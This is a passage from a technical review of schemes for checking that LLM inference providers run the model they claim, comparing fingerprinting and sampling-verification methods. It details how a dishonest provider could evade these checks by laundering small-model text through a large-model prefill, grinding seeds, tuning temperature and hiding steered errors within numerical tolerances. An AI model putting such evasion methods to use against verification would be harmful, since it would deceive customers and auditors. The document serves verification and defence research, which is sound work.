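| 1 | 0.991 / 0.666 | 0.921 / 0.512 | 0.848 / 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.9997 / 0.985 | 0.951 / 0.571 | 0.858 / 0.507 |
| 4 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.700 | 0.866 / 0.507 |
| 8 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.929 | 0.869 / 0.507 |
| 16 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.867 / 0.506 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main result is that Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 2 tokens. The last column is a reason to be careful with that number, because the fingerprint scores 0.848 from a single token at detecting a different seed, where it should do no better than chance. A different seed changes which tokens the provider picks, but the forward pass over those tokens is exactly right.

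Karvonen and colleagues explain that each dishonest run used one hardware setup while the honest pool mixed several, so a classifier can detect the hardware instead of the cheating. The stricter score removes nearly all of this effect, so it is the better guide. By that score, detection of 4-bit weights reaches 0.985 with 2 tokens and is near-perfect with 4, while the FP8 cache takes about 16.

Substitutions are easier to detect in the two smaller models, where 1 to 4 tokens are enough to reveal 4-bit weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 4 tokens reveal an FP8 cache when the fingerprint has 8 numbers per token. Activations provide far more information than the text. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, which examines only the chosen tokens, needs about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B and several thousand to detect the FP8 cache.

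None of the nine configurations has 8-bit weights, the case where Ong and colleagues found a small margin. Karvonen and colleagues did generate such answers, though, and their token scores suggest that 8-bit weights are about as hard to detect as an 8-bit cache. These are the 99.9th percentiles of the token scores:

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 weights | 1.03 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
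| FP8 cache | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 2.69 | 3.11 | 3.07 |

If activations follow the same pattern, a verifier that can detect the FP8 cache should be close to detecting FP8 weights too.

Whether a check catches a quantized copy depends on more than the number of bits. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests another scheme, in which the provider releases short summaries and the verifier compares them with a range calibrated on the fp16 model. The scheme flagged 8-bit and 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 7 billion weights, with AUCs mostly above 0.96. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught the 8-bit copy of Qwen 1.5B in only 11 percent of cases on math prompts, 4 percent on code and 45 percent on general prompts. A verifier would need to measure the detection rate for each model it checks.

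### What it costs to detect an FP8 cache

A provider can send more or fewer numbers per token, so Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the smallest fingerprint that detected the FP8 cache at a given AUC. They took windows of 32 tokens and recorded 1 to 64 numbers per token on 1 to 32 of the tokens. These AUCs are the stricter kind, with at most 1 percent false positives, and the verifier always used an H200. The table gives bytes per token, with Activation-DiFR before the slash and TOPLOC after it.

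| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

When the provider and verifier both use an H200, either fingerprint needs less than a byte per token, so Activation-DiFR's roughly two-to-one advantage hardly matters in practice. When the provider uses an A100, the choice of fingerprint and the threshold both matter.

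These sizes count one byte for each recorded number. A bf16 number takes two, so the real sizes would be double unless the provider compresses the numbers further. By the same count, TOPLOC's standard proof of 128 values per 32 tokens costs 4 bytes per token. That is less than the 7.25 bytes TOPLOC needs in the A100 case to reach even 0.95, so a single standard proof would probably fall short there however well the verifier chose its threshold, and the verifier would have to combine several. (The comparison is rough, because Karvonen and colleagues select the largest entries of each token separately, while TOPLOC selects them from all 32 tokens together.)

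Detection may also be easier than the A100 column suggests. All the dishonest runs used an H200, so the classifier had to separate honest runs on an A100 from dishonest runs on an H200. If a provider compressed the cache on an A100, its values would presumably contain both the A100's noise and the compression error, and so differ more from the verifier's.

### Changes with little or no testing

A provider could lightly fine-tune the model to favor certain products or opinions, though this would save no computing time. Ong and colleagues write that slight training updates are much harder to detect than a change of model, but give no measurements. Anchuri and colleagues limit their guarantee to models that behave substantially differently from the original, which leaves out most light fine-tunes.

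INTELLECT-2 shows why fingerprints need to distinguish similar fine-tunes even when no provider is malicious. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights at every step, and contributors are supposed to generate answers with recent weights. A contributor who keeps using old weights is in effect running a slightly different fine-tune of the same model. Jaghouar and colleagues have contributors compare a SHA-256 hash of each download with a reference hash, which protects honest contributors from corrupted files. Their description of the TOPLOC check doesn't include a test of whether it can distinguish one step's weights from the next.

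Baser and colleagues did test subtle changes, as part of the case for their own scheme. They report that TOPLOC misses three kinds of attack:

- noise added in early layers
- low-rank edits to the weights, which change each weight matrix in only a few directions, as many light fine-tunes do
- prompts with a name or an adjective swapped

TensorCommitments reports that TOPLOC caught nearly all the taco prompts but only 82.59 percent of attacks overall, while its own method caught 96.02 percent. The reported improvement over TOPLOC is 12 percent for injected noise and 48 percent for tampered prompts.

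I put little weight on the exact figures, because the same comparison lists 0 percent detection accuracy for a check that uses the complete last-layer activations, which the text presents as an upper bound. A TOPLOC proof contains no information that the complete activations lack, so a sensible comparison of the full vectors couldn't do worse. The general finding is still plausible, since Ong and colleagues also expect small prompt edits to be hard to detect. Baser and colleagues blame the missed detections on both fixed thresholds and the restriction to the largest entries, so better calibration might catch some of these attacks.

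Some small prompt differences are easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues checked the tokens returned by five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, and three diverged from the reference more than an 8-bit copy did. Two of the three used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their divergence. But that text comes before every conversation, whereas a swapped adjective may affect only a few words of one answer.

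There are few measurements of how well the fingerprints catch pruned models, from which the provider has removed whole layers or parts of them. Ong and colleagues argue that a pruned model that reliably reproduced the original's last activations would perform just as well, so the customer would lose nothing. They allow for an exception if the original is undertrained. The argument works for the complete activation, because it determines the score of every token, but is weaker for TOPLOC, which compares one entry in a thousand and tolerates differences of several percent.

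*VeriLLM* (2025), a design for networks in which each machine runs a few of the model's layers, claims that its checks would detect both pruned layers and quantized weights. If a share α of the recorded values is wrong by more than the tolerance, a check of n random values misses the problem with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Reducing that to 1 percent takes 44 values if α = 0.1 and about 4,600 if α = 0.001. Removing a layer should make α large, but quantization could make it tiny, or zero if every error stays within the tolerance. The design leaves α to calibration experiments, so the formula doesn't establish that quantization is detectable.

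KV cache compression has been tested mainly in its mildest form. Karvonen and colleagues tested only FP8, and Ong and colleagues didn't test compression. Storing the cache in 4 or 2 bits should be easier to detect because the rounding errors are larger. Other methods discard the stored values of tokens that the model rarely attends to. Those methods could leave most activations almost unchanged but cause a large error when later text depends on a discarded token.

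An averaged score is bad at detecting rare errors like that. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling bug that affected 1 percent of tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average of the clipped token scores missed a mild version, in which the sampler picked one of the top two tokens at random. A score that counted only the most extreme deviations detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. A verifier looking for discarded cache entries may need to track extreme deviations in the same way. It would also need long conversations, where cache compression saves the most memory, and 512-token answers are too short for that.

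The fingerprints have also had little testing on large models. Llama 3.1 70B is the largest model in the substitution tests of TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR, and Ong and colleagues used it only for the easy case of swapping whole models. The only mixture-of-experts model tested is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is far smaller than a model like Kimi K2 that needs 16 GPUs. When the provider and the verifier both ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H200 with vLLM, they chose the same token about 99.9 percent of the time. When the provider used Hugging Face's software instead, agreement fell to about 95 percent, roughly the same as for a copy with compressed weights. Karvonen and colleagues can't say whether the mixture-of-experts design or the current software caused the drop.

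## Text the model did not write

In the substitution tests so far, the model that wrote the answer also produced the fingerprints. A provider can instead have a small model write the answer, then run the prompt and finished answer through the large model in a single prefill, just as the verifier will. That pass produces the large model's genuine last hidden states for that text, so the provider can build valid TOPLOC proofs from them. Ong and colleagues describe this attack and write that TOPLOC can't detect it. They say detection would require inspecting how the provider sampled the tokens, which they leave out of scope.

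A tighter threshold doesn't help, because the provider used the right weights on the right text. Its fingerprints may even match the verifier's better than an honest provider's would, because it and the verifier both run a prefill.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls this trick "laundering". Every scheme that records numbers from the forward pass and rechecks them on the finished text is vulnerable to it, including Activation-DiFR. Singh claims that LOGIC is an exception because it samples positions from the generated part of the answer. In Singh's tests, honest operators running Llama 3.2 3B got p-values above 0.999, and operators running the 1B model got about 0.006. But the operators running the 1B model reported that model's own log-probabilities. An operator who launders the text can run the 1B model's output through the 3B model as a prefill and report the 3B model's log-probabilities,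 which will agree with the verifier's.

### What laundering saves

Suppose that decoding an answer with the large model costs 1 unit, a prefill over the same tokens costs 0.25, and decoding with the small model costs 0.1. A provider that passes off the small model's text as the large model's then pays 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, which is 65 percent less than an honest provider pays. This leaves out the cost of processing the prompt, which both must do. The dishonest provider can avoid a noticeable delay by streaming the small model's text and running the prefill afterwards.

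Karvonen and colleagues argue that activation fingerprints still remove the incentive to cheat, because a provider using a degraded model would also have to run the correct one, "incurring the same computational and memory costs" it wanted to avoid. They are right about memory, because the provider still has to load the large model's weights. The argument about computation is weaker, because a prefill takes much less compute time than decoding. Any improvement that speeds up the recheck also speeds up laundering. Prime Intellect reported that verifying a proof in the SYNTHETIC-2 run took a median of one twenty-fifth of the compute time of the original inference. At that ratio, laundering would take 0.14 units.

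The compute saved by laundering depends on which model writes the text. If a quantized copy decodes with half the compute of the original, the total is 0.75 times the compute of honest inference. If the copy needs 0.8 times the original's decoding compute, the total rises to 1.05, more than honest inference uses. Laundering therefore saves the most with a much smaller model, whose text should also be the easiest to tell from the large model's.

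### Looking for improbable tokens

The verifier's prefill also gives the probability that the large model assigned to each token in the answer. Jaghouar and colleagues used these probabilities for two checks during the INTELLECT-2 training run in May 2025.

The simpler check is for answers that were cut short, which a contributor might do because long answers take more compute. An answer had to reach the model's maximum length or finish with the end-of-sequence token, which the model produces when it is done. The large model also had to give that token a probability above 0.1, so a contributor couldn't just insert it anywhere.

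This rule can reject honestly generated answers. Suppose an answer has 20 paragraph breaks, and the model has a 0.02 probability of stopping at each one. An honest sampler will stop at one of them about a third of the time, and the check rejects every answer that stops this way. The problem is smaller for a model that rarely assigns much probability to stopping before the answer is complete.

The other check uses the probabilities of all the tokens. When the large model samples its own text, most tokens have a probability near 1, and the number of tokens falls as the probability approaches 0. A small model sometimes writes a token, such as a wrong name, to which the large model assigns a probability near 0, and these tokens add a second peak there. Jaghouar and colleagues rejected answers with this pattern, but they report no detection rates.

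Karvonen and colleagues' data suggest roughly how large the second peak would be. Their sampler chose only from the 50 most likely tokens, and within those only from the smallest group holding 95 percent of the probability. When they rechecked honest answers from Llama 3.1 8B, at most 0.05 percent of the tokens fell outside this group. For answers from a 4-bit copy, the share was 0.92 percent, or about nine tokens in a 1,000-token answer. That is hardly enough to make a visible peak, although a simple count would reveal them. A smaller model should produce more tokens outside the group.

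A provider who knows about the check can work around it, because the laundering prefill gives the provider the same probabilities the check uses before the answer is sent. Wherever the small model wrote an improbable token, the provider can substitute a more likely one and let the small model continue from there. This takes extra passes, but the small model still writes most of the text. The provider can also lower the small model's temperature so that it samples improbable tokens less often. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, lowering the 4-bit copy's temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 reduced the share of excluded tokens from 0.92 to 0.39 percent.

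### VeriLLM's cross-check

*VeriLLM* lists the attack as "Forged Output via Small Model" and proposes a token–state cross-check against it. The verifier recomputes the last hidden states for the submitted text, decodes a token from them, and compares it with the token the provider returned. *VeriLLM* argues that several of the checked tokens will almost certainly differ unless the forged text is identical to the large model's true output.

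This check requires the model to have a single correct output, which it does under greedy decoding, apart from near-ties. The protocol's equations assume greedy decoding, but they compare only the last token of the answer. In a finished answer that token is normally the end marker, and a small model often stops where the large one would, so the check needs to cover many positions to be useful.

With random sampling, there is no single correct output. When Karvonen and colleagues rechecked answers with a different random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator), the recheck chose the same token as the original at only 76 percent of positions for Llama 3.1 8B, 79 percent for Qwen3 8B and 85 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A verifier drawing its own random numbers would therefore find mismatches at 15 to 24 percent of positions in honest answers. If it tolerated that many mismatches,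 it would also accept a lot of text from a decent small model.

*VeriLLM* reports catching more than 99.8 percent of forged outputs in its tests, but that rate may not hold for random sampling without a shared seed. Its discussion of truncated answers mentions having the verifier repeat random decoding from a fixed seed, which would fix this gap in the argument.

Another of the protocol's defenses depends on splitting the model's layers among machines. A scheduler passes each token's hidden states from one machine to the next, with signatures that fix the order. A machine holding only a few layers can't replace this exchange with one prefill of its own. But an operator that controlled all the machines could draft the text in advance, run the prefill, and release the results one token at a time. The signatures wouldn't expose this, because they record the order of the messages but not when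 the operator did the computing. The defense is also unavailable when a provider runs the whole model, because there is no exchange between machines to inspect.

### Making a random choice repeatable

If the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers, the verifier can work out which token the large model should have picked. How it does this depends on the sampling method, which in most modern inference engines, including vLLM, is the Gumbel-Max trick.

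The model gives each candidate token i a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The sampler draws a random number gᵢ for each candidate from the Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where T is the temperature. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the rule becomes greedy decoding.

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. A Gumbel number is −ln(E), where E is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with an average of 1. The token with the largest ℓᵢ − T × ln(Eᵢ) is therefore the one with the smallest Eᵢ / e^(ℓᵢ/T), which is itself an exponential waiting time with rate e^(ℓᵢ/T). The chance that a given token has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities.

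The seed determines the numbers gᵢ, which contain all the randomness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) computes them from a hash of the seed and the token's position, so a verifier can regenerate the noise for any position directly.

### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR turns this into a test that needs nothing from the provider except the text and the seed. The verifier runs its prefill, adds the noise, and finds the token t̂ that it would have picked. If the provider returned t*, the score for that position is

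δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*]),

with all logits taken from the verifier's run. The score is zero when the tokens match. Otherwise it measures how far the provider's token fell short of winning.

Suppose the answer has reached Feynman's place of birth, the temperature is 1, and there are only three candidates. These are the verifier's numbers:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
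|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Queens" | 2.0 | 57% | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "New" | 1.5 | 35% | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| "Far" | 0.0 | 8% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The correct token for this seed is "New", although "Queens" is more probable. Three providers use the same noise:

- An honest provider on another GPU computes the logits 2.02, 1.48 and 0.01. Its totals are 2.12, 2.38 and −0.39, so it picks "New" and scores 0.
- A quantized copy computes 2.3, 1.4 and 0.1. Its totals are 2.4, 2.3 and −0.3, so it picks "Queens" and scores 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3.
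- A small model computes 0.9, 0.7 and 2.2. Its totals are 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, so it picks "Far" and scores 2.4 + 0.4 = 2.8.

If the noise for "New" had been 0.61, the verifier's top two totals would have been 2.11 and 2.10. The honest provider would then have picked "Queens", but its score would have been only 0.01. This is why Token-DiFR measures the gap instead of just counting mismatches.

If the verifier's sampling filters exclude the provider's token altogether, the score is infinite until clipping reduces it to a set maximum.

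### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues write that the provider and the verifier choose the same token more than 98 percent of the time. This holds for the two smaller models, which matched at about 99 percent of positions in every honest setup, but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which matched at 97 percent with one A100 and less with Hugging Face's software. A 4-bit copy matched at 92 to 93 percent of positions in all three models, so most of its tokens are the ones the full model would have chosen.

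The verifier therefore needs many tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the ordinary AUC before the slash and the stricter one after it.

| Tokens averaged | Different seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
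| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

With 4-bit weights, 300 tokens are enough to reach an ordinary AUC above 0.999, but near-perfect detection by the stricter measure takes up to 1,000 tokens. The score fails to detect when a provider uses a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but this change barely affects the tokens and saves the provider nothing.

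These results also apply to laundering. In the 4-bit runs, the copy wrote the text with the correct seed and the verifier scored it with the full model. If the provider had also run the full model to make valid fingerprints, the text and the scores would have been the same. Fingerprints can reveal a 4-bit copy within a few tokens, but only if the provider makes them from the copy's activations, so they don't speed up the detection of laundering.

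Karvonen and colleagues didn't test text written by a smaller model. It should be easier to detect than text from a 4-bit copy, since a smaller model's logits differ more from the large model's. Text from an 8-bit copy would be much harder to detect, but laundering it saves little or nothing.

### Why temperature tuning doesn't work

A verifier without the seed can still calculate the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the large model gives to the answer's tokens. The large model tends to give lower probabilities to text from a cheaper model, which raises the cross-entropy. For Qwen3 8B, the average cross-entropy was 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 for the 4-bit copy.

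The provider can remove this difference by lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.89, the 4-bit copy's average cross-entropy fell to 0.37, and detection based on cross-entropy dropped to nearly chance. The same change raised the copy's average Token-DiFR score from 0.05 to 0.06, while the average for honest runs still rounded to 0.00.

Many different texts have the same average cross-entropy, so the provider has plenty of room to adjust its output. Fixing the seed removes almost all of that room. Karvonen and colleagues found that when an honest run diverges, typically only two or three tokens are plausible at that position. INTELLECT-2's probability check also works without a seed, but it uses the whole distribution of probabilities instead of the average. It may therefore resist temperature tuning better, though nobody has reported a test of this.

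### Who chooses the seed

The provider shouldn't be able to choose the seed after seeing the text. After the laundering prefill, it could try seeds until the large model's sampler reproduced the small model's answer. Each attempt takes little compute because only the noise changes.

In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cross-entropy was about 0.5, or a probability of about 0.6 per token. Even if the small model's text were equally plausible, an exact match would take about 150 attempts for a 10-token answer and about 5 × 10²¹ for a 100-token answer. The trick is therefore practical only for short answers, and customers can prevent it by sending their own seed with each request.

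Providers would have to accept such seeds and disclose their sampling method. vLLM already takes a seed for each request, and its sampling code is public. Some of Hugging Face's software uses a different method. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the token that brings the sum past that number. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for this method. For more complicated samplers, they suggest adding small random errors to the logits, running the sampler about 1,000 times, and counting how often it picks the provider's token.

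Prime Intellect lists "reproducible Gumbel sampling proofs" among the additions in TOPLOC v2. In the announcement, it promises a paper but doesn't explain how the proofs work or how much tampering they detect.

If a provider won't accept seeds, a customer can request greedy answers, which need no random numbers, and check that each token has the highest logit. This works for any open-weight model and will reveal an accidental misconfiguration. A dishonest provider can easily get around it because the request includes the temperature, so the provider can serve the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting.

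None of this helps customers of closed models, who have neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt. In Song's design, the provider commits to a sampling rule in advance and gives a zero-knowledge proof that a random selection of tokens followed it. At the default settings, the provider can break the rule for just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens makes the proofs take 6.6 times as much computation.

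### Honest speculative decoding

Ong et al. and Singh call laundering "speculative decoding", but the term usually means a legitimate way to speed up a model, in which a small "draft" model proposes several tokens and the large model processes all of them in one pass. Under the standard rule, set out in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), the provider accepts each token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the probability the draft model gave the token and q is the probability the large model gave it. After a rejection, the provider draws a replacement from the positive part of q − p, rescaled to sum to 1, and discards the rest of the draft.

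| Token | Draft p | Large model q | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The totals equal q, so the customer gets text with exactly the large model's distribution. Karvonen and colleagues report that this is often two to three times faster. Laundering follows the same procedure but accepts every drafted token. Song makes the same distinction, treating laundering as legitimate when every token in the final text obeys the sampling rule.

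Laundering therefore saves less when the alternative is honest speculative decoding. If speculation cut the cost of honest work from 1 to 0.5, laundering at 0.35 would save 30 percent instead of 65. (On a busy server, speculation saves less than its speedup suggests, because the large model also spends computation on drafts that the provider throws away.)

Providers can also compromise between the two by loosening the acceptance rule to keep more of the draft. *Secure Speculative Decoding* includes an algorithm that mixes the exact rule with a looser one in adjustable proportions. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) warns that loosened rules can lower quality and distort the output distribution in ways that are easy to overlook. A customer who paid for the large model's output would want to know about this, even if the provider meant no harm.

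Ordinary Token-DiFR would wrongly flag honest speculative decoding under the standard rule. Speculative decoding uses the sampler's random numbers differently, so its tokens would match the verifier's about as often as if the seed were wrong, and Token-DiFR detects a wrong seed within about 100 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose a modified test in which the provider records whether each token was accepted from the draft, drawn as a replacement, or added after a fully accepted draft. The verifier runs both models over the text and checks that each recorded decision is consistent with the seed. In the example above, if a provider accepted every A, the verifier would detect a violation at about half of them, because the random numbers at those positions should have led to a rejection.

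They haven't tested this, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own checks, with one exception. In that version, the provider computes the token the large model would pick under the shared seed and accepts a drafted token only if it matches. The output is then what the large model would have written alone, apart from rounding, so the verifier can use Token-DiFR unchanged.

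## Attacks that stay inside the tolerance

A provider that launders text sends genuine fingerprints. A dishonest provider can also send slightly wrong ones, because the verifier treats any difference below its threshold as numerical noise. Under TOPLOC's bf16 limits, the verifier ignores up to 38 of the 128 entries and accepts differences of several percent in the rest.

A dishonest provider can shift the output more than rounding noise of the same size would, because it can choose the direction of its errors. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, every entry is off by 0.01, and a change of 1 in any entry moves the gap between two candidate tokens' scores by 0.02, up or down. If the errors have random signs, as rounding errors roughly do, they mostly cancel, and the gap moves by about 0.01 × 0.02 × √4,096 = 0.013. If the provider picks every sign to favor one token, the gap moves by 0.01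 × 0.02 × 4,096 = 0.82, which more than doubles that token's odds against the other. A verifier that measures only the size of the errors gets the same result in both cases.

A provider running the right model could change an answer by adding errors that stay within the tolerance. This takes extra computation, because the provider has to work out which errors to add. To save money, it would need a cheaper model whose errors also stay within the tolerance, and it has much less control over the direction of those errors.

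### Two limits for every operation

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operator (a single step of the arithmetic, such as a matrix multiplication) in a model. The provider commits to its result, and a challenger who reruns the model and gets a different result can dispute it. The two then narrow the disagreement to one operator whose inputs they agree on, so only that operator's output needs a ruling. All the computation is in fp32.

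The theoretical limit follows from IEEE 754, the standard that defines how computers round. In fp32, each operation changes its result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When a computer adds n numbers, the total error is therefore at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

For 4,096 numbers, the limit is 0.024 percent of the sum of their absolute values. An honest run would reach it only if every rounding error had the worst possible size and sign. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic limit, which assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. It replaces n − 1 with 4√(n − 1), which makes it 16 times tighter for 4,096 numbers, and it holds with a probability of at least 99.93 percent.

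The other limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on several types of GPU. For each operator, they compared the results between every pair of GPUs and recorded percentiles of the differences (the 1st, 5th, 10th and so on up to the maximum). They kept the largest value at each percentile and multiplied it by 3 as a safety margin. These limits restrict an attacker more than a single maximum would. Because only 1 percent of the elements may exceed the 99th-percentile limit, the attacker can't push all of them up to the maximum.

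For transformers, the differences they measured were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

### What the attacks on TAO achieved

The attacker in these tests is the provider, which knows the model, the input and all the thresholds. It can add an error to any operator's output, as long as each error stays within the limit. It can't change the weights, because the model's owner has committed to them. For each input, Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how far they scored below the model's top answer, picked one from each fifth of the ranking, and used an optimizer to push the model toward each one. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, as a range where the five groups differed.

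| Limit on each operator | Qwen3 8B, next token | BERT-large, text classification | ResNet-152, image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 6.4 to 12.6% | 14.6 to 58.6% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0.6 to 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured profile | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured profile, relaxed threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yao and colleagues report that attacks on the theoretical bounds succeeded up to 2.4 percent of the time, but that figure is for the probabilistic version. The true worst-case bounds did far worse. On Qwen3 8B, even the failed attacks under those bounds closed 89 to 98 percent of the gap on average.

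The zeros for the measured profiles offer limited reassurance because the attack was mostly tested on very unlikely tokens. Qwen3 8B has a very large vocabulary, so even a token picked at random from the top-ranked fifth is usually very unlikely. Judging by the averages that Yao and colleagues report, the target tokens started with scores roughly 18 to 25 points below the leader's. With the thresholds relaxed threefold, the attack moved the gap by a little over 2 points, far too little to close it. But the shift hardly depended on the size of the starting gap, so an attacker could probably change many choices where the gap is only 2 points, meaning the leader is about seven times as likely as its rival. Such close choices are common. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a new random seed changed the chosen token at 15 to 24 percent of positions.

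It's also unclear whether the thresholds "relaxed threefold" are looser than those TAO normally uses. TAO's standard thresholds already include a safety factor of 3, and Yao and colleagues use the same symbol for that factor and for the relaxation in the attack tests. If the two are the same, the last row of the table describes ordinary operation. Even at the tightest setting, the attack moved the gap by about 0.8 points, enough to reverse a two-to-one lead.

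Yao and colleagues suggest that the provider commit in advance to a rule for breaking near-ties, such as picking the candidate that comes first alphabetically. This helps honest machines agree, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can move a gap by 2 points, because the attacker can also move the gap across the threshold where the rule starts to apply.

### Checking every step or only the last vector

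Suppose the agreed computation doubles 1 three times, giving 2, 4 and 8. A provider that instead multiplies by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.005 gets 2.1, 3.99 and 8.00. This passes a check of the last number, but a check of the first step would show 2.1 instead of 2.

TOPLOC checks only the final activation, so the provider can do anything in the earlier layers as long as that activation ends up close enough. TOPLOC's tolerance has to cover the noise from the whole model. In TAO, the tolerance for an operator covers only that operator's noise, and a TensorCommitments audit has to allow for the noise of only one layer.

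The disadvantage is that an attacker gets a small allowance at every operator, and the models Yao and colleagues tested have 1,000 to 5,000 operators, so small errors could add up. They found that honest differences between GPUs stayed around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ from the first operator to the last, with some local spikes but no steady growth. That is good news for honest providers but weak evidence about attackers, since honest errors don't all push in the same direction. The attack results are better evidence because the optimizer produced the 2-point shift using all the allowances combined.

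### Why bf16 leaves more room than fp32

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how precision affects the scope for attacks within the tolerance. The paper's system, AFTUNE, divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers. The provider records the activations at the block boundaries and sends the client a hash of each. To check a block, a secure processor on the provider's side recomputes it from the recorded input, then divides the length of the difference between the recomputed and recorded outputs by the length of the recorded output.

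The attacker can add an error at every boundary. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest errors that changed the model's prediction, either to any other answer or to one they had chosen. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and two image models with several block sizes, and compared these errors with the noise from honest recomputation.

In bf16, the errors needed for a successful attack were often within or near the range of honest noise. In those cases, no threshold can reject the attacks without also rejecting many honest runs. In fp32, the noise was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack produced errors clearly above it. Using 64-bit numbers widened the margin further than a verifier needs. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend fp32 as the minimum precision for verifying inference.

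Larger blocks give the attacker fewer boundaries to tamper with, so the smallest successful error grows. But the honest noise also grows because each recomputation is longer, so changing the block size is no substitute for better precision. Late layers are the easiest to attack because an error there passes through few layers before it reaches the output.

This result is more reassuring for fp32 than TAO's, where an attacker could still move scores by a point or two. The difference may come from the number of places where the attacker can alter values, since a 32-layer model has at most a few dozen block boundaries but thousands of operators.

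TOPLOC's 258-byte proofs use bf16, the format that Jin and colleagues advise against. Ong and colleagues give much stricter thresholds for fp32, but the provider and the verifier would both have to compute in fp32 to benefit. If the provider runs in bf16, its rounding errors are in the record whatever the verifier does. Storing a 70-billion-weight model in fp32 takes 280 gigabytes, so it needs at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs instead of two, and the customer would be paying for them mainly to get a stricter check. A stricter threshold also wouldn't stop a provider from changing the text more easily by altering how it picks tokens, which TOPLOC doesn't check.

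Time pressure partly protects bf16 users, because the attacker has to solve an optimization problem for every answer while the customer waits. Jin and colleagues call this a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee. It doesn't protect a customer who submits a batch of documents in the evening and collects the results in the morning.

Tampering with the weights during fine-tuning was much harder to hide. Even in bf16, the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor or flipped a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger than the noise from recomputing the training steps.

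### Changes that spare the largest entries

TOPLOC's proofs leave out about 999 activation entries in every thousand, and Baser and colleagues built their attacks around this. Suppose that no entry of the final activation moves by more than ε. If the smallest of the k largest entries leads the next one by more than 2ε, the same k entries stay on top, and each of them changes by at most ε. With entries of 20, 15, 9 and 8 and k = 2, the lead is 6, so an attacker could move every entry by almost 3 without affecting which two the fingerprint selects. (It would still have to keep the values of those two within tolerance.)

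In a real proof, the 128th and 129th largest entries are probably almost equal, so this condition will rarely hold exactly. But TOPLOC accepts up to 38 mismatches, so the attack can still pass if some entries are replaced.

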